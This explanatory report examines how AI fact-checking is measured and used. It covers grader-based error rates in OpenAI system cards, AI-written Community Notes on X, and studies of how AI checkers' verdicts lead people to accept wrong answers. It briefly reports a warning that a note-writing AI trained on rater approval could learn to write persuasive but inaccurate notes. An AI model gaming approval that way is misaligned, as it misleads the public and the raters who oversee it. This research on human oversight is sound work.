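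Having o3 grade its own answers could make its error rate look too low, because it may accept its own mistakes as correct. This bias would favor o3 over gpt-5-thinking, but gpt-5-thinking's error rate was still less than a fifth of o3's.

Later system cards report lower error rates but give less evidence about the grader's accuracy. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in five areas, including law, finance and current events. OpenAI again used a grader with web access but reported no new comparison between the grader and people. At such a low rate, even a few false alarms or missed errors would change the result considerably. The grader could also miss an error by finding the same misleading web page as the model.

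For the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, OpenAI switched to testing on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the smaller improvement per answer to GPT-5.5 making more claims in each one.

The formula for repeated runs of a verifier also shows how this can happen. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 10% and n = 10, this is about 65%. If a new model lowers e to 7.7% but makes 13 claims per answer, the probability is still about 65%. The new model helps a reader who needs one fact, but barely helps one who needs the entire answer to be correct.

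Flagged conversations make a hard test, but they give new models a small advantage, as thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI chose the conversations because an older model had failed in them, so a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but in different places, would look better than the older one on this set.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also uses flagged conversations and adds a second measure, whether the new model repeats the exact error that the user flagged. This is easier to grade because the user has already pointed out the flaw, although users can be wrong. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI doesn't describe the grader in that part of the card or report how well it agrees with people.

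The error rate in Astra's launch announcement also changed twice, from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the set-up and the run. A change of about two points is enough to halve an error rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the card didn't even give the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how much of the variation is due to chance.

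### AI-written Community Notes

System cards use claim checking to count errors, and people rarely see the individual critiques. On the social media platform X, critiques take the form of Community Notes, which are short, sourced comments that users attach to misleading posts. AI systems have also been able to propose notes since September 2025. X labels AI-written notes as such, and shows a note to the general public only if enough human raters find it helpful.

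A simple majority isn't enough. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* describes the algorithm, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The average rating is μ, and i_u is how generous rater u usually is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, accounts for what remains. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the viewpoint term explains their ratings and i_n stays low. To get a high score, a note needs approval from people who usually disagree.

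In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran the first independent field test. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI writer searched the web and X for evidence and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly as helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
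| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

X showed fewer of the AI-written notes, but these were at a disadvantage because they often came after the human notes. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings.

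In individual ratings, however, the gap between AI and human notes varied with the rater's politics. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18, but the numbers of AI and human notes that would have been shown did not differ significantly.

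The AI notes had the largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that the AI writer did best where authoritative sources exist, which is also where a search engine helps a claim checker most.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, an AI system that their team runs at SpaceXAI, X's parent company. From June 2 to 29, 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed Community Notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings.

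The low share of ratings is partly due to careful selection. The system predicts which posts will get a helpful note, drafts several candidates and rejects most of them. A separate model checks the early ratings and can delete a note after only three. Even so, raters found a note helpful on only 8% to 11% of the posts where the writer submitted one, depending on how the system had found the post. Speed also helps. The Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one, so it now often has the head start that Li and Bakker's writer lacked.

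AI and human writers mostly covered different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some human writers may never have seen the post.

None of these figures measures whether the notes are true, and all of them count a false note as a success if raters accept it. Raters may reject many false notes, especially since they can follow the links. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but AI writers had not yet joined the system.

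This matters because the Community Writer learns from what raters found helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* warned in 2025 that such a writer might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. X's rules also reward raters' approval. An AI writer can publish 50 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. Before it can publish, it must pass automatic checks that its links work, that its notes aren't abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinions. The Community Writer has additional filters, including one that compares a post's images with those in the cited source, but its main quality filter predicts whether raters will find a note helpful.

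The ratings measure how often people accept AI-written critiques, but not how often they accept invalid ones. To find that out, experts would need to check a random sample of AI-written notes, both accepted and rejected, without seeing the ratings.

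## What fact-checking help does to people's accuracy

Researchers who know in advance which claims are true can measure how often people accept a model's wrong verdicts. In most experiments so far, a model's help raised people's average accuracy. But people who saw the model's verdict and reasons often did worse than unaided people on claims the model got wrong.

### Explanations and retrieved passages

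*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested fact-checking help on 200 claims, half of them true, from a game in which players read Wikipedia and try to write statements that other players will misjudge. The researchers chose claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check.

They gave 20 claims each to 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw one of these:

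- ten paragraphs that a search tool had retrieved from Wikipedia
- a short explanation in which ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) said whether the claim was true and why
- both the paragraphs and the explanation
- two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. People were also much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53 with passages. But their accuracy differed greatly depending on whether ChatGPT had judged the claim correctly. The table shows this split for all five groups, including the people who never saw the explanation.

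| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 35% means the wrong explanations misled people. People agreed with 87% of the right explanations and 65% of the wrong ones. The formula for accepted critiques, with p = 0.78, a = 0.87 and b = 0.65, implies that about 83% of the explanations they accepted were right, not much more than the 78% of all explanations that were right. Someone who copied ChatGPT's verdict every time would have been right more often than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

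People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that they found an explanation convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that supported it. A better model would probably contradict itself less often, giving people fewer clues to its errors.

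Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when they were right and lowered it by 19 points when they were wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would give a higher average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time (19/27). More accurate models should therefore make explanations look better on average. But a person whose job is to catch the model's mistakes needs to do well on the claims the model gets wrong, and passages were clearly better for those.

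Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance. On claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, about the same as with passages. On the other claims, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when it argued for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when it argued against it. A reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to tell which ranking was wrong.

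People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Giving people the sentences a checker is unsure about

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report a much larger study, run at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

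The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the same sentences. Like SAFE, this checker looks up each claim in a sentence. It then selects word-for-word quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

The checker repeats this process 50 times per sentence. A program discards any output in the wrong format, and the majority verdict among the rest is the checker's answer. Its confidence is the share of the remaining outputs that agree with the majority. If 32 outputs remain and 24 of them call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 75%.

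The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

Jain and colleagues therefore kept the checker's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used the majority vote for these 280. In a later run, people also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280. The next table shows how each arrangement affects the total.

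| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Right, of the 280 | Right, of the other 1,638 | Right, of all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker | 169 | 1,513 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People with search results and quotations | 237 | 1,513 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. Unaided people add 31 correct verdicts, and people with quotations add another 37. That is a useful gain, given that people judge only 15% of the sentences.

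The best arrangement in the table still leaves 168 wrong verdicts, and 125 of them are among the 1,638 sentences that no person judged. Even if people had been right about all 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. This approach can't catch a mistake that the checker makes in all 50 outputs, because the checker's confidence is then 100% and nobody would look at that sentence.

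Two things suggest that 91.3% is a little optimistic. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off with the same sentences they used to measure the result. The run with quotations was also open to people from the earlier runs, who had already practised.

### Which parts of the checker's output helped

To find out what to show people, Jain and colleagues had ten separate groups of about 72 people each judge the accuracy of sentences for which the checker had low confidence. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different selections from the checker's search results, quotations, reasoning about each claim, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

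Here are the results for four of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences. These are averages of individual people's accuracy, so they are lower than the majority-vote figures above.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
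| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The "about 45%" is inferred from the other figures. The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so if x is people's percentage accuracy on the rest, 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × x = 69.8, which gives x = 45.

Jain and colleagues measured under-reliance as people's errors on sentences the checker had judged correctly, and over-reliance as the fall in accuracy, compared with no help, on sentences it had judged wrongly. Verdicts with reasoning produced the least under-reliance and the most over-reliance. Only search results combined with quotations significantly raised accuracy when the checker was right without lowering it when the checker was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference, so the selection of quotations seems to matter.

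Showing people only quotations may be safer than also showing them the checker's verdict, because a checker can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. With only the quotation, readers can reach a different conclusion without having to overrule a verdict.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts with reasoning can harm. Accuracy rose from 67.3% without help to 73.3% with quotations, with a p-value of 0.023. But Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The paper also gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, which would reduce the gain from six points to four. The over-reliance on verdicts with reasoning had a p-value below 0.001.

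People over-relied on the verdicts even though the instructions told them to be critical and the display repeated that the information could be misleading. In a further test, people were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but they relied on wrong verdicts just as much. If over-reliance is partly a choice to save effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, a bonus this large should have reduced it. People may have already been trying and couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong.

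In a later wave, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. On those uncertain sentences, they did slightly better without help than the less practised people had done with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

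When these practised people judged the uncertain sentences without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. So some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% in the earlier runs may have come from practice instead of quotations. A developer who tests a tool on new raters may therefore choose one that is useless or harmful a few months later.

### Researching an answer that a model has already given

In the Google DeepMind study, people could help because they were more accurate than the checker on the sentences they received. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined a less favourable situation, in which people know little about the subject and the model is usually right. Their questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

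In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions and gave the probability that each answer was right, then asked GPT-3.5 about it for as long as they liked. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answers were right for exactly three of the four. They also taught people ways to test the model, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself.

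People's accuracy rose from about 55% before they talked with the model to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer from the information it gave them, or did both.

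These figures imply that people agreed with the model on about 82% of the questions it answered correctly and 62% of those it answered wrongly. Si and colleagues' participants agreed at similar rates, 87% and 65%, even though they read a fixed explanation and couldn't ask questions. Being able to question the model didn't make people much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which made them more cautious. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other half. They were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other half, but the test of whether they had improved more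 was not significant. Their stated probabilities were less accurate on the whole, because the model is right three times out of four and caution about its answers is therefore often misplaced.

Seven minutes per question may have been too little, so the second study gave people more time and internet access. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer by GPT-4, and then did about 20 minutes of online research, which they recorded on video. They knew that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also saw a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

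The group with research questions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The questions may have failed to help partly because many were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers held the best researchers back, but some people could answer most of these questions with a search engine.

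Most worryingly, researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

Wrong answers usually contain many true statements, so confirming a statement that most wrong answers also get right should barely raise a person's confidence. Suppose a person gives GPT-4's answer a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1, and then confirms a definition it used. If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers get such definitions right, the person should multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability only to 76%. If only half of wrong answers got them right, the multiplier would be 0.95/0.50, and the probability would rise to 85%.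 A person who moves to 85% in the first case is too confident, even though everything they read was true.

Confirmation bias may be only part of the cause, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where the most prominent web pages mislead non-experts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by tracking the confidence of people who search without knowing the model's answer.

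### Specialists who review a checker's objections

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists, doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty, and AI systems wrote a long report on each question. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged sentences sampled from them.

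About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or citing the wrong source. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment, and they reported high confidence, but they were right on only 60.8% of the test sentences.

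The specialists then reviewed the work of three AI checkers, one after another, each stronger than the last. They didn't know how good the checkers were. Each checker gave a verdict and reasons for each sentence. When a checker disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared the two sets of reasons and changed the label only if the checker's evidence or reasoning was stronger. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first review, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

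For the first review, Huang and colleagues report how often the specialist and the checker were right. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of test sentences:

| Specialist at first | Checker | Sentences | Specialist right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

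The checker alone was right on 104 of the 143 sentences (73%), and the specialists alone on 87 (61%). Together they were right on 115 (80%). Unlike the participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies, these specialists did better with help than either they or the checker did alone. They corrected 32 of the 40 errors that the checker exposed and accepted only 4 of its 23 wrong objections.

A useful measure of under-reliance is how often people adopt the right answer after starting with a wrong one. For over-reliance, it is how often they keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it. These rates were 80% and 83% for the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study.

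*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted 64.3% of its correct answers when they had been wrong, but kept only 64.6% of their own correct answers when it was wrong. The specialists resisted wrong advice more often, but there were only 23 such cases, so chance could explain much of the difference.

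The table also shows that this kind of review can't correct an error when both sides accept the same false sentence, because there is no disagreement to review. Both sides had misjudged 16 sentences, and all 16 judgments stayed wrong until a stronger checker objected.

The rise in accuracy from 61% to 80% is somewhat hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 sentences in the hidden tests contained planted errors. A person who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%, so some of the improvement could have come from specialists simply becoming more suspicious. Still, they must have accepted at least 33 false sentences initially, since they made 56 mistakes and only 23 sentences were sound.

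The later gains may also have come from the specialists returning to many of the same sentences several times. A comparison group that looked again without a checker's objections would have shown how much the extra time helped. All three reviews together took about half as long as the original judgements, because fewer sentences were in dispute each time.

### Why help works in some studies and not in others

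The effect of help on average accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right on a fraction q of the claims, and help raises people's accuracy by g points on those and lowers it by l points on the others, then:

change in accuracy = q × g − (1 − q) × l

The next table gives the changes in three of the studies. Huang and colleagues compared the same people before and after help, while the other two studies compared separate groups.

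| Study and help | Model right | Change when model was right | Change when model was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, explanation | 78% | +26 | −14 | +15 |
| Si and colleagues, passages | 78% | +18 | +5 | +14 |
| Jain and colleagues, everything except confidence | 60.5% | +15 | −17 | +3 (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations | 60.5% | +8 | +3 | +6 |
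| Huang and colleagues, first review | 73% | +31 | −10 | +20 |

In all three studies, people who saw a verdict with reasons became less accurate on the claims that the model got wrong, though specialists' accuracy fell the least. The studies differed more in whether gains on other claims outweighed these losses. In the Google DeepMind study, the two nearly cancelled out because the researchers had given people the sentences on which the checker was most likely to be wrong. Using people only for cases that are difficult for an AI saves labour, but those are also the cases in which its verdicts are most likely to mislead them.

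The gains also depend on what people know that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who asked the model more than one question were less likely to answer correctly. The simplest explanation is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But if the first explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as models learn more of what only people know now.

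This helps explain the contrast between the freelancers and the specialists. Without help, the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model. The specialists were right on 23 of the 39 test sentences that the first checker got wrong. They had also written a verdict and a justification before they saw the checker's reasons, which gave them something to compare those reasons with. Stating an opinion first is not enough by itself, because the freelancers did so too.

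Difficulty matters because people can only correct errors they can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which contain all the information needed to answer them. People who read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. With explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, more than with any other kind of help in the study. A reader can follow each step of an LSAT explanation on the page, but an explanation of a factual claim may depend on information that isn't there, such as how many games Joe Torre won.

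Evidence may also not help when a claim is too hard to check in the time available. Participants in Si and colleagues' study could check most claims against a few sentences of Wikipedia, but Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim in a research report could take hours. A rater with ten minutes for such a claim will probably have to judge the checker's reasoning instead of the evidence.

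Whether people see a verdict also matters, but one recent study suggests that seeing one may do less harm when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score, and could open two source documents with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI's confidence was high or low.

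People rated the documents as the most useful information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them if the explanation seemed weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, adds that explanations did not increase over-reliance. This can be consistent with the earlier studies, because the comparison group also saw the AI's verdict. The experiment shows that adding an explanation to the verdict did no further harm, but it doesn't show that the verdict itself was harmless.

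The researchers' trial run suggests that the task affects how much people rely on the AI. When people were asked whether a claim was true, without a time limit, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use an AI's advice, so they changed the question and set a five-minute limit. A developer who wants independent judgements could instead ask whether the claim is true and set no time limit. Putting the documents in the same window probably helps too, since Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time.

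Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from the text how reliable each one was. For 18.5% of Si and colleagues' claims, the ten paragraphs found by the search tool lacked at least one sentence needed to check the claim. ChatGPT's explanations were right 67.6% of the time on those claims and 80.4% on the others. People who relied on the passages also did worse on the claims with missing evidence.
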